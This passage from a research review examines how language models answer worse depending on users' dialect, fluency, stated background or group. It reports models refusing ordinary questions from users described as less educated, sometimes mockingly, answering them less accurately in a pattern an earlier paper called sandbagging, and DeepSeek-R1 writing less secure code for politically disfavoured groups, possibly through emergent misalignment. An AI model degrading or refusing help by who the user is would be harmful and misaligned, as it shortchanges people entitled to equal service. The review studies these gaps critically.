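A prompt with a low content score may be less informative as well as less fluent. If a user leaves out what a letter is for, a worse letter is hardly unfair, since a native speaker who left it out would get one too. The instructions for making the prompts give this objection some support, because the lowest content level required the translating model to make ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". The judge then compared each reply with the full request, so it could penalise a model for omitting details that were not in the prompt.

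Zhou and colleagues checked whether the translations lost meaning. People rated how well 100 of them preserved the original request, and the average rating was 4.13 out of 5. Ratings were no lower for prompts with a lower intended level of content (correlation −0.11). A comparison of embeddings of the Chinese and English versions also showed almost no relationship between intended skill and similarity of meaning.

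This is reassuring about the translations in general, but an average of 4.13 means some prompts did lose information. The checks also used the level the translating model was told to aim for, while the equation uses the score a judge gave the finished prompt. A translation that accidentally dropped a detail could have received a low content score whatever its target level.

The researchers also ran a matched-pair analysis, comparing the replies to pairs of Chinese requests that meant nearly the same thing but were translated at different levels of skill. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better replies, organization made almost no difference, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies. But matching the Chinese requests doesn't ensure that their translations say the same things, so the analysis can't rule out the objection for content. It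 also used only the three models from the mirroring test.

The effect of mechanics is stronger evidence that fluency itself causes a shortfall, because misspelling a word seldom removes information. Mechanics had one of the largest effects in the main analysis and a positive effect in the matched pairs. The effect of content is weaker evidence until someone repeats the test with prompts that people have individually checked for missing details.

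The judge is also only moderately reliable. On 100 replies, its ratings correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's ratings, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.71 after a correction for chance. Random errors by the judge would make the estimates less precise without favouring either kind of prompt. A second judge scored the prompts for fluency, and its average scores correlated at 0.47 with the known levels of 656 essays by real learners. Errors in these scores could have distorted the estimated effects of the separate skills, which are already difficult to tell apart. A model wrote all the prompts to imitate Chinese speakers' English, so the results may not apply to real learners' writing, or to speakers of Arabic or Spanish.

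### Dialect in training text

The most basic explanation for dialect gaps is that training text contains very little dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 public collections of training text for documents in African American English. It found them to be 0.007% of the documents in the widely used RedPajama collection and at most 0.18% in any other.

Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents that the search program had labelled as African American English in C4, another large collection. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the program's confidence was marginal, but in only 23% where it was highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

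Developers filter their training text to remove obscene or low-quality pages, and this makes the shortage worse. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep text in standard English than text in African American English. One of the oldest methods deletes any page containing a word from a block list, mostly of obscene terms. In C4, which exists in versions with and without this step, the block list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American English, from 447,032 to 280,604. The 37% is only a rough figure because some of these documents were song lyrics and the labels are unreliable.

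The block list also changed which features of the dialect remained. Leaving out "to be" was the most common feature the researchers detected before filtering, but it was far less common afterwards. The same feature confused Rufus. Amazon hasn't published what it trained Rufus on, so the connection is only suggestive.

Pan and colleagues measured rarity from the model's side with perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gave the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

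exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ).

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Converting questions into dialect raised perplexity substantially, most of all for Singaporean English, which also had the largest losses overall. Unnatural sentences from the converter would also raise perplexity, so they may explain some of the increase.

### Recognising the variety

A model may also misidentify the variety a user is writing. *DialectLLM* tested 17 models on conversations in nine national varieties of English, and the best model identified the variety correctly only about 70% of the time. In uncertain cases, the models tended to choose American or British English. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified Canadian English in 33% of conversations and labelled it American in 31%, while one large Qwen model labelled it American in 69%.

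Misidentifying a dialect matters when a word has different meanings. In an example from *DialectLLM*, a shopper asks an assistant to buy red pants, which are trousers in the United States and underwear in Britain. But the study doesn't show that misidentification causes most of the errors in other tests. A model can answer a question correctly without knowing that it is in Canadian English, and short messages often contain nothing that distinguishes one dialect from another.

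### Reward models that favour standard English

The reward models that developers use later in training can also handle dialect badly. The 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were less accurate on text converted into African American English. For example, when a standard English prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal, but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a reply that supplied a PIN. Another model gave the higher score to a sympathetic answer to a question about putting down a sick dog, but to a refusal when the answers were in African American English.

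The researchers also paired prompts in African American English with replies in either variety. All 17 models scored the standard English replies higher on average, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations, though part of the difference may be due to the awkwardness of the converted replies. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to answer in standard English whichever variety the user wrote in.

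Answering in standard English isn't necessarily poor service. In *DialectLLM*, linguists judged that chatbots should avoid using up to 90% of a dialect's catalogued grammatical features, depending on the dialect, though they should understand them. Speakers of six varieties preferred replies with only the features the linguists approved 81% of the time, and replies with the full dialect 4% of the time. The lower accuracy is therefore a clearer shortfall than the use of standard English.

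### Remedies

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try. Step-by-step instructions helped GPT-4o but not GPT-4. Pan and colleagues cite research in which a significant gap remained when the model first translated the prompt into standard English.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, has improved a model's ability to recognise language varieties. *DialectLLM* fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its generated conversations. This raised the model's accuracy at identifying which of nine varieties a text was written in from 38.9% to 58.3%, measured on real text from six countries. The model therefore learned something about real dialects as well as generated ones, but this result doesn't show that its answers to users improved.

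In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) gave three small models more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries, and then retrained the models to follow instructions. The table shows scores before and after these two steps on GLUE, a test of language understanding in standard English, and on VALUE, a version of GLUE in African American English.

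| Model | GLUE before | GLUE after | VALUE before | VALUE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap between the standard English and dialect tests shrank for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at the dialect test. Llama's gap narrowed mostly because its standard English got worse, and Gemma got worse at both.

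Painter and colleagues also tried to teach the models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using a second program that rewarded them for using features of the chosen variety. Judges could recognise the results as dialect. People and language model judges compared the methods on only one model, and the text they found most dialectal did not come from the method that optimised most strongly for the reward. Scores on benchmarks of dialect understanding hardly changed either way, so testing how well a model understands a dialect is a poor way to measure how well it writes one.

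Pan and colleagues propose the narrower approach of training models on questions altered by the few grammatical rules that harm performance most. Harvey and colleagues suggest something similar for Rufus's handling of the missing verb. Neither team tested its proposal. Because several of the harmful rules occur in more than one dialect, a small amount of such training might help many users, and it would be easy to check whether it lowered scores in standard English.

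## Gaps that follow from what the system is told about the user

Unlike dialect or learners' English, a description of the user can leave the wording of a question unchanged, but the answer may still get worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), three MIT researchers placed short user biographies before exam questions and checked whether models answered some users less accurately. The study appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2026. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, all of which were already old by then.

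The idea came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, that paper measured "sandbagging", a tendency to endorse misconceptions when the user appears less educated. It compared only "very educated" and "very uneducated" users, on one dataset and with models that the public couldn't use. It also gave no scores for prompts without a user biography, so a gap could have meant worse answers for the less educated users or better answers for the more educated ones.

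The MIT researchers used multiple-choice questions, 1,000 on science from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The main biographies described four people. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes, "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy comes from a small town in Texas and "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei comes from a Russian village, had little schooling and writes broken English. Each model also answered the questions with no biography. The researchers counted refusals as failures.

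On TruthfulQA, Claude, GPT-4 and Llama were all significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy fell clearly, Llama's fell less reliably, and GPT-4's small losses were not significant. MIT News' *Study* overstates these results by reporting significant drops for all three models on both tests.

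### One biography, two levels of schooling

Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with very similar wording and identical hobbies, in which only the level of education changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
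|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude's score on science questions was almost normal when the user was described as an educated Iranian, but 25.5 points lower when the user was described as a less educated Iranian. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama's score fell for every user described, and was about as low for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian.

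But a single biography is weak evidence for a claim about a group. With a different biography of a less educated Iranian man, from a second set of six less educated users, Claude scored 79.8 on SciQ, 10 points more than in the table. GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ with each of those six users, although it had no significant loss with the matched pairs. Llama lost 12 to 15 points with the same six users but nothing with a third set of six highly educated users, whose biographies the researchers adapted from the web pages of real doctoral students. The second and third sets suggest that Llama performed worse for less educated users, which the matched pairs don't show.

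Country had no consistent effect by itself. Among the doctoral students, Claude's TruthfulQA scores were below its baseline for the Iranians (75.8 for the man, 72.3 for the woman) and above it for the Chinese students (82.2 and 81.0). These three sets produced 96 comparisons with the baseline, and the study uses significance thresholds as loose as 10%, so about ten comparisons would pass by chance if biographies had no effect. Claude's 26-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

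### Refusals and mock dialect

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% for educated foreigners and 3.6% when it was given no biography (the baseline). GPT-4 and Llama didn't refuse less educated foreigners more often than their baselines. For the five less educated Iranian and Chinese users whose scores the study lists, Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 percentage points below its baseline across the two tests. Its refusal rate for less educated foreigners was about 7 points above the baseline, so refusals probably explain more than half of the loss. Claude didn't refuse less educated Americans more often than the baseline, so the loss in accuracy for them must have come from wrong answers.

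The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for educated users and for the other two models. At a refusal rate of 10.9%, that 43.7% would be about 5% of all questions.

Some of these replies were clearly poor. Claude told one user that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It declined to tell a user described as a less educated Russian which bombs release most of their energy as heat, but answered the same question when given no biography. Other topics it refused included anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks.

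Other replies look more like confused role-play. When asked about the amniotic egg, Claude answered in the user's voice: "My schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things." The prompt was a biography followed directly by a question, with nothing to show that the biography described the person asking. Claude may have treated the biography as a character to play. A few of the mocking replies also contain the right answer ("Bar graph is right answer"). If the researchers counted these as refusals, the refusal rate is somewhat too high.

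Poole-Dayan and colleagues think that biases in the training data may be partly responsible. They suggest that training on people's ratings may also contribute, because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their existing beliefs, and because models may learn to avoid answering people they could misinform. They did not test these explanations. They also acknowledge that their invented biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

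### Swapping names in real conversations

Eloundou and colleagues used a much weaker cue and far more realistic requests. They took 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users had sent between late 2023 and January 2024, and kept only the first message of each chat because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. They then gave the user a different name, stored either in ChatGPT's Memory feature or in Custom Instructions (a profile that users write themselves), and generated new responses.

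To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal details and had GPT-4o read and compare the responses, so that they saw statistics instead of chats. The examples they published and the ones they showed to human raters came from public collections.

GPT-4o rated the quality of responses from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. Across 100,000 chats, the average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between male and female names and by at most 0.15% between races. None of these differences was statistically significant. The results cover only one model, GPT-4o-mini.

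In the test for stereotypes, GPT-4o compared one response to a female name with one to a male name, without knowing which was which. It judged whether giving the first response to women and the second to men would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model being tested picks each meaning half the time regardless of the name. By chance, a quarter of the pairs will match the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, so this model would score zero.

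The net rate for gender was below 0.1% over random chats for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the other models. On 19 selected tasks, it was roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, than before it. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names, so the low rates for race are less certain.

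Side-by-side comparisons showed small differences that did not appear in the ratings. GPT-4o judged that the response to the female name used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. It also found slightly more context and more specific examples in responses to male names. People often disagreed with GPT-4o about which response was simpler (a correlation of 0.48). Few users would notice a difference this small.

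### Why the two studies disagree

| | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Biography in the user's message | First name in a stored profile |
| Groups | Education, English proficiency, country | Gender, race |
| Tasks | Multiple-choice exams | Real requests to ChatGPT |
| Scoring | Answer key | Ratings by GPT-4o |
| Largest quality gap | 25.5 points (matched biographies) | 0.15%, not significant |

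The strength of the cue probably explains part of the difference. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave seven models the same questions with six kinds of cue to the user's group and collected about 10.5 million responses. When the cue was a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), responses differed significantly between groups in 1 of 24 comparisons. This rose to 9 when the cue was real people's earlier conversations, and to 20 when users stated their group in their own message. OpenAI's method resembles the weakest of these cues, and the MIT method resembles the strongest.

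OpenAI's Custom Instructions also come with a warning to the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and should not be mentioned unless it bears directly on the question. The MIT prompt had no such warning.

But a more explicit cue doesn't always have a larger effect. In an appendix, Eloundou and colleagues report that the profile "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." led to lower ratings for harmful stereotypes than female names did. Stating a gender openly may trigger behavior the model learned from training against stereotypes, while a name like "Ashley" does not. Weeber and colleagues mostly measured advice or opinions, where a difference between groups isn't necessarily a difference in quality. One exception was a test of whether medical claims were true, on which accuracy for non-binary users could be more than 5 points lower than for men.

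The effect of a user's name also depends on the model. The MIT researchers made male and female versions of each doctoral student by changing only the name, and Claude 3 Opus was significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for the women. GPT-4, the only OpenAI model in that study, changed little in most of the tests, which is consistent with OpenAI's findings for GPT-4o-mini.

OpenAI didn't test the effect of education, so the two studies don't conflict on it. Its prompts also came from paying subscribers, who may ask different questions from people like Jimmy and Alexei.

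Finally, OpenAI's measure could have missed a gap like the one the MIT study found. GPT-4 and Llama lost accuracy for less educated users mainly on the TruthfulQA questions designed to trip models up, and such questions are rare in ordinary use. Suppose they make up 2% of chats, one group gets 4 percentage points more wrong answers on them, and each wrong answer lowers the rating by 2 points on the five-point scale. The group's average rating would fall by 0.02 × 0.04 × 2 = 0.0016 points, or less than 0.04%, which is well below the 0.15% that OpenAI couldn't distinguish from chance. The drop would be even smaller if GPT-4o missed some of the errors.

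### Programmers and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the MIT experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but related tests exist. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The prompts described the developer the model was assisting, using 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. The models wrote over 35,000 programs, which the researchers checked against test cases.

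When Gemini was given a description of the developer, its programs passed 1.5 percentage points less often on average, and 3.6 points less often for the worst-served developer. GPT-OSS did 3.4% to 5.7% better with a description than without one, so the gains for the best- and worst-served developers differed by only about 2.3 percentage points. Differences in style and maintainability were negligible, and security flaws followed no pattern by developer. However, up to 65% of responses contained some trace of the description, such as a greeting from the developer's culture.

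*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, 2025) had 100 invented users ask models the same factual questions and used embeddings to measure how similar each model's answers were. Grok-4 was the most consistent, scoring 0.91 out of 1, and the least consistent model scored 0.67. These scores don't measure accuracy, since two users can get different facts that are all true. Randomness in text generation alone would also lower the scores somewhat.

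### DeepSeek's code for disfavoured groups

A description can also specify whom the work is for. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 variants of the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have influenced the results.

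A language model judge rated the security of each program. It agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sample programs. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without added context, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%.

That one figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each variant produced 250 programs. If the baseline also comes from 250, an 8.2-point difference has a p-value of about 0.03. It is one of the largest differences among 120 variants, and chance alone could produce a few that large. CrowdStrike says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't publish the rate for each.

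R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases its written reasoning included a remark that the group was sensitive and a detailed plan for the requested program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so the model must have learned to refuse these requests in training.

Earlier figures from the same company complicate the political explanation. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports that about 23% of code was flawed normally, compared with over 42% for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that R1 refused 61% of the Islamic State requests. The largest effect was therefore for requests that many governments and companies, not just Beijing,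 would want a model to refuse.

The coding tasks stayed the same, so the experiment shows that something in the added words affected the model's behaviour, but not why. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. A model that has learned to treat Falun Gong as bad might then write bad code for it. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions two other possible causes, deliberate sabotage and training data that contains worse code from some regions.

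Testing Western models with the same words would help separate these explanations. If their code also got worse for Tibet, Chinese political training could hardly be the reason. CrowdStrike ran such tests but published only the Western models' baseline rates, so the national security publication Lawfare could "only assume they were not as bad". No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment.

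### Stored memory

A chatbot with memory can add personal details from earlier conversations to questions that don't mention them. If a tenant mentions Nigeria once while asking about her deposit, the chatbot can store the fact and add it to her later questions about tax, medicine or her children's homework. Those questions wouldn't mention Nigeria, so she would have no reason to suspect that it was affecting the answers. Any disadvantage from the stored fact would also affect her repeatedly.

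How a chatbot stores what it is told about a user may also matter. Eloundou and colleagues found that ratings for harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as high when ChatGPT got the user's name from Memory as when it got the name from Custom Instructions.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of stored profiles. They invented 30 users and wrote two versions of each, one with money, connections and an advantaged family, and one without. They put a profile in the system prompt and asked 15 models questions about other people's emotions, such as how Kevin feels when he gets an unexpected promotion. The user's life has no bearing on how Kevin feels, and the researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because reviewers thought the answer might depend on a person's background. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of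 the models.

| Model | No memory | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Adding any user profile lowered Claude's score far more than switching from an advantaged user to a disadvantaged one. The score fell 10.8 points with an advantaged user's profile and a further 2.7 with a disadvantaged user's. Ten of the 15 models scored higher for advantaged users. That split could easily arise by chance, but the ten included the six models that were most accurate without memory.

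The test has 33 questions, each worth 3 points, so Claude's gap between the two kinds of user is less than one question. The significance tests are also hard to trust. The study reports a fall from 54.55% to 54.08% as significant for one small model, but not a rise from 72.73% to 75.58% for another. A longer test might or might not confirm the 5-point gaps for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

Fang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with pairs of answers to general questions. Two small models were trained to prefer the answer that was correct and noted that the user's profile was irrelevant. After 500 examples, Gemma-2-2B went from scoring 5.5 points higher for privileged users to scoring 2.3 points higher for disadvantaged ones, and Qwen-3-1.7B's gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models also answered more of the emotion questions correctly, but their instruction-following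 scores fell by 4.1 and 2.1 points, perhaps because a profile and an instruction both come before the question.

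## When outputs about one group are more alike

A researcher can find a gap in accuracy by marking answers one at a time, but has to compare whole sets of outputs to find a gap in diversity. In an invented example, a schoolbook publisher asks a chatbot for 100 short stories about people from Vermont and 100 about people from Nigeria. The main characters from Vermont are 25 teachers, 25 farmers, 25 engineers and 25 carpenters. Those from Nigeria are 70 nurses, 20 taxi drivers and 10 shopkeepers. Each nurse might be an interesting character, so a reader would notice the lack of variety only after reading many of the stories.

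Researchers call this pattern homogeneity bias, which means portraying members of one group as more alike than members of another. If the chatbot wrote about nurses 70% of the time wherever the characters came from, the books would be repetitive, but they wouldn't show this bias because there would be no gap between the groups.

### Measures of variety

The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. A researcher can calculate, for instance, what share of the one- and two-word sequences in each text rarely occur in the others. This takes little computation and is easy to check, but ten versions of one plot can score well if each uses different words, and nonsense scores even higher.

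Embeddings can detect a repeated plot in different words. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of texts is the mean pairwise similarity, and a higher average means less diversity. The score depends on which embedding model the researcher uses, and it combines similarity in theme, tone and sentence structure.

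Two other measures work on categories, such as the characters' jobs. Probability of differentiation is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs fall into different categories. If pᵢ is the share of outputs in category i, the chance that both fall into the same one is the sum of the squared shares, so

P = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the Nigerian characters, this is 1 − (0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.46. For the Vermonters, it is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75.

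Entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how hard it is to guess the category of the next output. It is easier to interpret as exp(H), the number of equally common categories that would be just as hard to guess. For jobs, exp(H) is 4 for the Vermonters and about 2.2 for the Nigerians.

Both scores depend on how finely the researcher sorts the outputs. If she split the 70 nurses into 30 hospital nurses, 20 midwives and 20 school nurses, the Nigerians' probability of differentiation would rise to 0.78, and they would appear more varied than the Vermonters.

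### Sameness that affects everyone

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that language models repeat themselves and one another whatever the subject. In its main example, 25 models each answered the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. The paper describes two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and almost the same prompt. They had another model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, while the remaining labels covered 35 other images. The entropy measure gave an effective number of 6.2 images. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and among the 617 that centered on one, the effective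 number was only 1.9. A model can therefore look varied because it offers several metaphors within an answer, even when its main choice hardly changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the original paper judged similarity. It counted scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and averaged over its models, about 70% of the scores for repeated answers were that high. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity was about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will score higher than that even if they have nothing else in common. When they compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, the median was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs passed 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Without human answers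 to the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of the rest is peculiar to models.

Comparing groups with matched prompts avoids part of this problem. The shared topic and format raise similarity for both groups, so the comparison measures the gap that remains.

### 52,000 short texts

Social psychologists have found that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, but members of lower-status groups often see their own group as the more uniform one. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested whether ChatGPT reproduces this pattern. They asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts in 13 formats, including a biography, a horror story and a social media profile. Each text was about an African, Asian, Hispanic or white American man or woman. They collected 500 texts for each of the 104 prompts,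 or 52,000 in total.

They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt, then rescaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much more alike the texts about each group were.

| Comparison | Difference in similarity (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| African Americans, compared with white Americans | 0.33 |
| Asian Americans, compared with white Americans | 0.31 |
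| Hispanic Americans, compared with white Americans | 0.18 |
| Women, compared with men | 0.037 |

If the similarity scores approximately follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 60% of the time. For women compared with men, the figure is 51%, where 50% would mean no difference. The gender gap also varied by ethnic group. Texts about Hispanic women were 0.12 standard deviations more alike than texts about Hispanic men, while there was no gender gap for white Americans.

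Some of the texts about African American men are almost interchangeable. In one, the hero "shattered stereotypes with his compassionate heart", and in another he "defied stereotypes with his intelligence and compassion". GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to an ethnic minority, which explains part of the gap in similarity. But Lee and colleagues still found a gap when they looked only at texts about hardship, and when they looked only at texts that weren't.

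The phrase "white American" may have affected the comparison, since writers seldom mention that a character is white. Lee and colleagues think naming the race narrowed the model's portrayal of white people, so the true gap is larger than the measured one. But the unusual phrase could instead have made the texts about white Americans less routine, which would make the measured gap too large.

### Why the standard errors are too small

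The 500 texts from one prompt form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, and each text appears in 499 of them. If one text is unusual, all 499 of its similarity scores fall together, so they aren't 499 separate pieces of evidence. Lee and colleagues' statistical model allowed for differences between text formats but otherwise treated all 12,974,000 scores as independent. The resulting standard errors were tiny, about 0.00065 for the gaps between ethnic groups and 0.00047 for the gender gap.

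The size of the error depends on r, the correlation between two scores that share a text. With n texts, the correct standard error of an average is larger by a factor of

√(1 + 2(n − 2)r)

If r is 0.2, the factor for 500 texts is about 14. r can't exceed 0.5, and at 0.5 the factor is 22. Even then, the gap between African and white Americans would be 23 standard errors from zero and the gender gap would be 3.5, so shared texts alone don't overturn either result.

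The choice of prompts is a bigger source of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues assumed that the gap was the same in all 13 formats, so their standard errors don't measure how it would change in another format. They also used only one wording and one model.

A later experiment shows how misleading such standard errors can be. In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) gave 60 computer-generated faces to GPT-4o mini and asked for 50 stories about each. The faces came in pairs, a Black and a white version of the same person. Each batch of 3,000 stories produced about 1.1 million similarity scores. With the temperature at zero, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about white people by 0.33 standard deviations, and stories about women were more alike than stories about men by 0.35. The gaps are nearly equal, but the standard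 error was 0.0011 for race and 0.11 for gender.

The hundredfold difference comes from the statistical model, which allowed for the possibility that some combinations of faces produce more similar stories than others. The comparison between men and women used different faces, so this allowance greatly increased the uncertainty about gender. Each Black face had a white counterpart, so the differences between faces cancelled out in the comparison by race, and the model assumed that race had the same effect on every combination.

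Lee also ran the default settings in each of two experiments. The racial gap was 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other, each with a reported standard error of 0.0018. If those standard errors were right, two runs with the same settings would almost never differ by that much. Resampling whole faces or whole prompts, instead of individual pairs, would give a more realistic estimate of the standard error.

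### A test without embeddings

Embedding models are trained on human writing, so they may have absorbed the same bias. If a model's training text about Black Americans was mostly clichés, it might assign similar numbers to quite different stories about them. Lee and colleagues got the same results for ethnicity with six other ways of computing embeddings, but all seven used BERT or close relatives of it, which could share a bias. Their results for gender were less stable. Among Asian and white Americans, women appeared more uniform with some embeddings and men with others.

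Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, avoided embeddings by asking for answers of a single word or short expression. In a typical prompt, they told GPT-4 that an American, identified by name, was playing a sport and asked which sport it was. They covered 18 activities and used 15 names for each of eight groups, with 50 answers per name. They calculated the probability of differentiation for each group. The table gives some of the results by ethnicity.

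| Activity | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a sport | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Preparing food | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Commuting | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Watching a film | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Working | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Outputs about White Americans were not consistently more varied. GPT-4 gave people with Black names a wider range of meals and ways to get to work. Outputs about men were more varied than those about women for eight activities, less varied for nine and equally varied for one.

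Lee and Lai then replaced the word "person" in the prompts with "individual" and repeated the test. Only 7 of the 72 differences between groups met their standard for replication, though they had expected about 60. They concluded that homogeneity bias is brittle, and that earlier findings may reflect the embedding models.

The replication test was too strict, though. To estimate uncertainty, Lee and Lai drew 1,000 random samples of the names and recalculated each score. Sampling by name was a good choice, because there were only 15 names per group. On sports, the 95% intervals were 0.57 to 0.75 for Black names and 0.64 to 0.79 for white names, which overlap heavily. But the interval for the effect size of the same comparison is very narrow, from 1.22 to 1.41. It would take about 1,000 real observations per group to produce an interval that narrow, so Lee and Lai seem to have counted the random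 samples as data. Drawing more samples would narrow the interval further without adding evidence. Intervals like these would miss the original result most of the time, even if the results differed only by chance.

The scores themselves are better evidence. They show no general tendency to portray white Americans as more varied, and a few clear differences in the opposite direction. But one-word answers can't show whether two stories share a plot or phrasing, so the study doesn't refute the findings about longer texts.

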